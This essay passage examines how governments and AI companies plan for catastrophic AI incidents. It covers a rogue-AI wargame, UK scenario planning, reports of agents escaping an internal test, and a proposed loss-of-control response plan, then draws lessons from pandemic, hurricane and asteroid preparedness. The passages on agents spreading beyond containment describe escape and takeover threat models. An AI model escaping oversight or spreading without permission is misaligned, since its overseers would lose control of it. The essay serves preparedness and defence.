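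Exercises like these can reveal gaps in authority and knowledge, such as when nobody in the room knows who may close a data centre. Those gaps exist whether or not the scenario ever happens. The exercises can't show how likely the scenario is, because its writers decided what would happen. The Robot Insurgency was run four times, and running it 400 times would provide no more evidence about the chance of a real insurgency.

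They also give only weak evidence that a proposed remedy would work. Players asked for a way to trace attacks quickly but never had one in these four runs. Smith and colleagues may give players that ability in future runs and see whether it helps. Comparing groups with and without it would be much more informative, but the organisers would still have to decide how well the tracing worked.

### Government scenarios and company exercises

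The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds so that departments can test policies against them, and it gives no probabilities. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but many of the harms are difficult to contain with security measures. In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually every intellectual task, while competition makes safety a lower priority and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

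The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. Suppose a department plans to prevent misuse through agreements with a few leading AI companies. The plan might work in "Augmented Growth", where countries share standards, but it would be much less effective in "Open Frontier", where powerful models are widely available. The department could learn this without deciding which scenario is more likely.

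The Government Office for Science developed the original version in 2023, starting with five uncertainties that each had two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted to reduce the remaining 13 to five. A busy department can manage five worlds, but this procedure could discard a strange combination that later happens. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their AI crises could occur in at least two of the 2026 worlds, though most of the crises could not occur in "Slow Burn".

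In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic incident. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarises the scenarios, which centre on a cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, electricity or water. The cause could be criminals misusing a public model or, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test.

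Several insiders told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. Their expectation is a reason to prepare, but it is an opinion from unnamed people, and the exercises don't make it more reliable. OpenAI said that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

Much of the planning concerns politics. Companies expect public anger and want to brief Congress before it writes new laws. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* puts more emphasis on runaway AI, but it also describes plans to educate Congress after an incident. Such briefings aren't necessarily cynical, since legislators will need technical advice. But they do nothing to stop an attack, and companies that write the first draft of the rules in advance could weaken them. An exercise in which on-call staff have to decide at night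 whether to stop a test would do more for safety.

### A plan for losing control of AI

In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test, and they let it continue. With a response plan, OpenAI could have made that decision in advance. For example, if an agent reaches the internet without permission, the plan might require staff to stop the test and tell a named manager and a government contact within an hour.

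Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and companies start by agreeing on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one. Companies would then write rules for passing a warning up the organisation and practise them regularly. They would also prepare containment measures that staff can use quickly and adapt to the incident. Governments would set up reporting channels, protect employees who use them and work out how to coordinate with other countries.

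The players in the Robot Insurgency asked for communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China that officials would set up before a crisis. They also wanted rules for fighting an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough against such an opponent.

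Even a good plan might fail if it starts late. Many of the players thought an effective response could be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. The trigger may therefore be the most important part of a response plan. A low trigger will cause false alarms, but stopping a test for a day harms a company far less than letting its agents spread.

Although companies can stage unannounced drills to check whether staff follow a plan, they can't test whether the plan would contain an AI system more capable than any that exists. The best available evidence therefore comes from how planning has worked for other disasters.

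### Britain's influenza plans

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment, wrote a national strategy and drafted emergency legislation. It estimated that a flu pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people in the worst case, but in its 2017 public risk register it expected an outbreak of some other new infectious disease to kill up to 100.

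COVID-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the country's pandemic plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. The strategy assumed that the government could do little to stop a pandemic from spreading, so officials concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They had no system for testing and tracing contacts on the scale they needed. The influenza drugs did not work against a coronavirus.

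Some of the preparation did carry over. Hospitals used the stockpiled masks and gloves, though the stockpile lacked gowns. The draft legislation became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Public money for research on MERS, another coronavirus, had also helped Oxford scientists develop the technology behind their COVID-19 vaccine.

Britain was right to rank a pandemic among the greatest dangers it faced, but it mistakenly prepared in detail for only one kind. If planners had asked which capabilities would help against many diseases, they would probably have put mass testing high on the list.

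A wider choice of scenarios wouldn't have been enough, though. In 2016, officials held an exercise about MERS that raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise later that year, raised doubts about whether care homes could cope with patients discharged to free up hospital beds. Officials still hadn't fixed this weakness in spring 2020, when hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a test.

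### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. It pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, and the organisers estimated that it would kill more than 60,000 people. The officials worked in groups on rescue, shelter and medical care.

The scenario was close to what happened when Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. Estimates of the deaths range from about 1,400 to more than 1,800, far fewer than in the exercise, partly because many more people left before the storm than the organisers had assumed. Floodwalls collapsed in several places, whereas in the exercise water flowed over the top, but this made little difference to the people stranded by the flood.

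The planning was much less complete. Officials knew that perhaps 100,000 residents had no car, but they hadn't finished working out how to move them. A shortage of money had delayed follow-up meetings. After Katrina, thousands of people waited in the Superdome stadium, and the main evacuation by bus began only three days later.

Louisiana officials later credited the exercise with helping them organise boat rescues and emergency medical sites. The finished parts of the plan seem to have saved lives, while people were stranded because the transport plan was unfinished. The case is strong evidence against judging how prepared a government is by whether it has imagined the right disaster.

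### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out what the country's emergency services should be able to do. Twelve involved terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic.

Over the next 15 years, storms and COVID-19 killed far more Americans than terrorists did. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the choice of scenarios skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism, and that the old scenarios kept shaping it long after the main threats had changed. If AI planners wrote 12 scenarios about escaped models and three about everything else, rogue AI would similarly dominate the results, however careful their ratings were.

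Many of the capabilities were useful anyway. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2005 that most of those on the list applied to natural disasters as well as to terrorism. Responders to a hurricane can use radios that let police and ambulance crews talk to each other, and plans for sheltering people who have lost their homes, but not a detector for a particular poison.

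Preparation for terrorism also helped when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in 2013. The city's hospitals and ambulance crews had practised for mass casualties. Three people died at the scene, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston was also lucky that the bombs went off close to several major hospitals and that the race already had medical staff at the finish line.

The set of planning scenarios included a pandemic, yet the United States still struggled badly with COVID-19, so including a disaster in the plans is at most a first step.

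### Asteroids, a risk that people could measure

An asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck Earth 66 million years ago and contributed to the extinction of most dinosaurs. Nobody has seen an impact on that scale, but scientists can study the craters and count the asteroids that remain.

In 1998, Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the nearby asteroids more than one kilometre across within ten years. NASA reached the target slightly late, and none of the asteroids it found will hit the Earth in the next century. The survey, which for years cost only a few million dollars annually, greatly reduced the estimated danger simply by showing that most of the large asteroids would miss.

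Protection against smaller asteroids is less complete. NASA missed a 2020 deadline for finding 90% of those more than 140 metres across and has still found only about half. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and broken glass injured more than 1,000 people. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that people could deflect an asteroid if they found it early enough.

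The asteroid YR4 tested the warning system in early 2025. Astronomers had agreed beforehand to issue a formal notice if an object of its size had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. They issued the notice, more telescopes observed the asteroid, and within weeks the chance of impact had fallen almost to zero. This if-then commitment worked, and the modest first response left time to learn more.

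Asteroid planning shows that preparing for an extinction-level danger doesn't have to be vague or ruinously expensive, but asteroids are unusually easy to plan for. They follow known laws of motion and don't react to being observed. Astronomers can practise on a harmless one, while nobody can safely rehearse containment on a superintelligence. AI developers are also creating the danger they want to measure, and their next model may not behave like the last.

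Part of the approach still applies. Governments could pay for measurement early and agree on the level of danger that would trigger closer study. They could also test defences on weaker systems, as long as they remember that those defences may fail on stronger ones.

### Why failures are easier to remember

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders often foresaw the forces behind a crisis but did not plan for its hardest forms. Their examples are the September 11 attacks, the revolutions across the Arab world and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which upset a president's plans. These are examples of failure, as are most famous stories about disaster planning. A fair test would also include crises that leaders planned for successfully and plans that nobody ever needed.

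Successful planning attracts less attention because little seems to happen. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea made it easier to approve tests in an emergency. In December 2019, its health officials held an exercise about a family who caught an unknown pneumonia after visiting China. When COVID-19 arrived a few weeks later, the country quickly built one of the world's largest testing programmes. The recent memory of MERS may have mattered more than the exercise, but South Korea's success is at least as relevant to pandemic planning as Britain's failure.

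When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be impossible to tell whether preparing for it worked or wasted money. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the year 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers say that was because they had fixed the faults, while sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few problems. If planning prevents an AI catastrophe, people will probably have the same argument.

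People can judge a plan before a disaster by checking whether officials fixed the problems that an exercise revealed. Britain had completed fewer than half of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived. A government that runs an AI exercise could publish the recommendations, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and report to the legislature each year on which ones it has completed.
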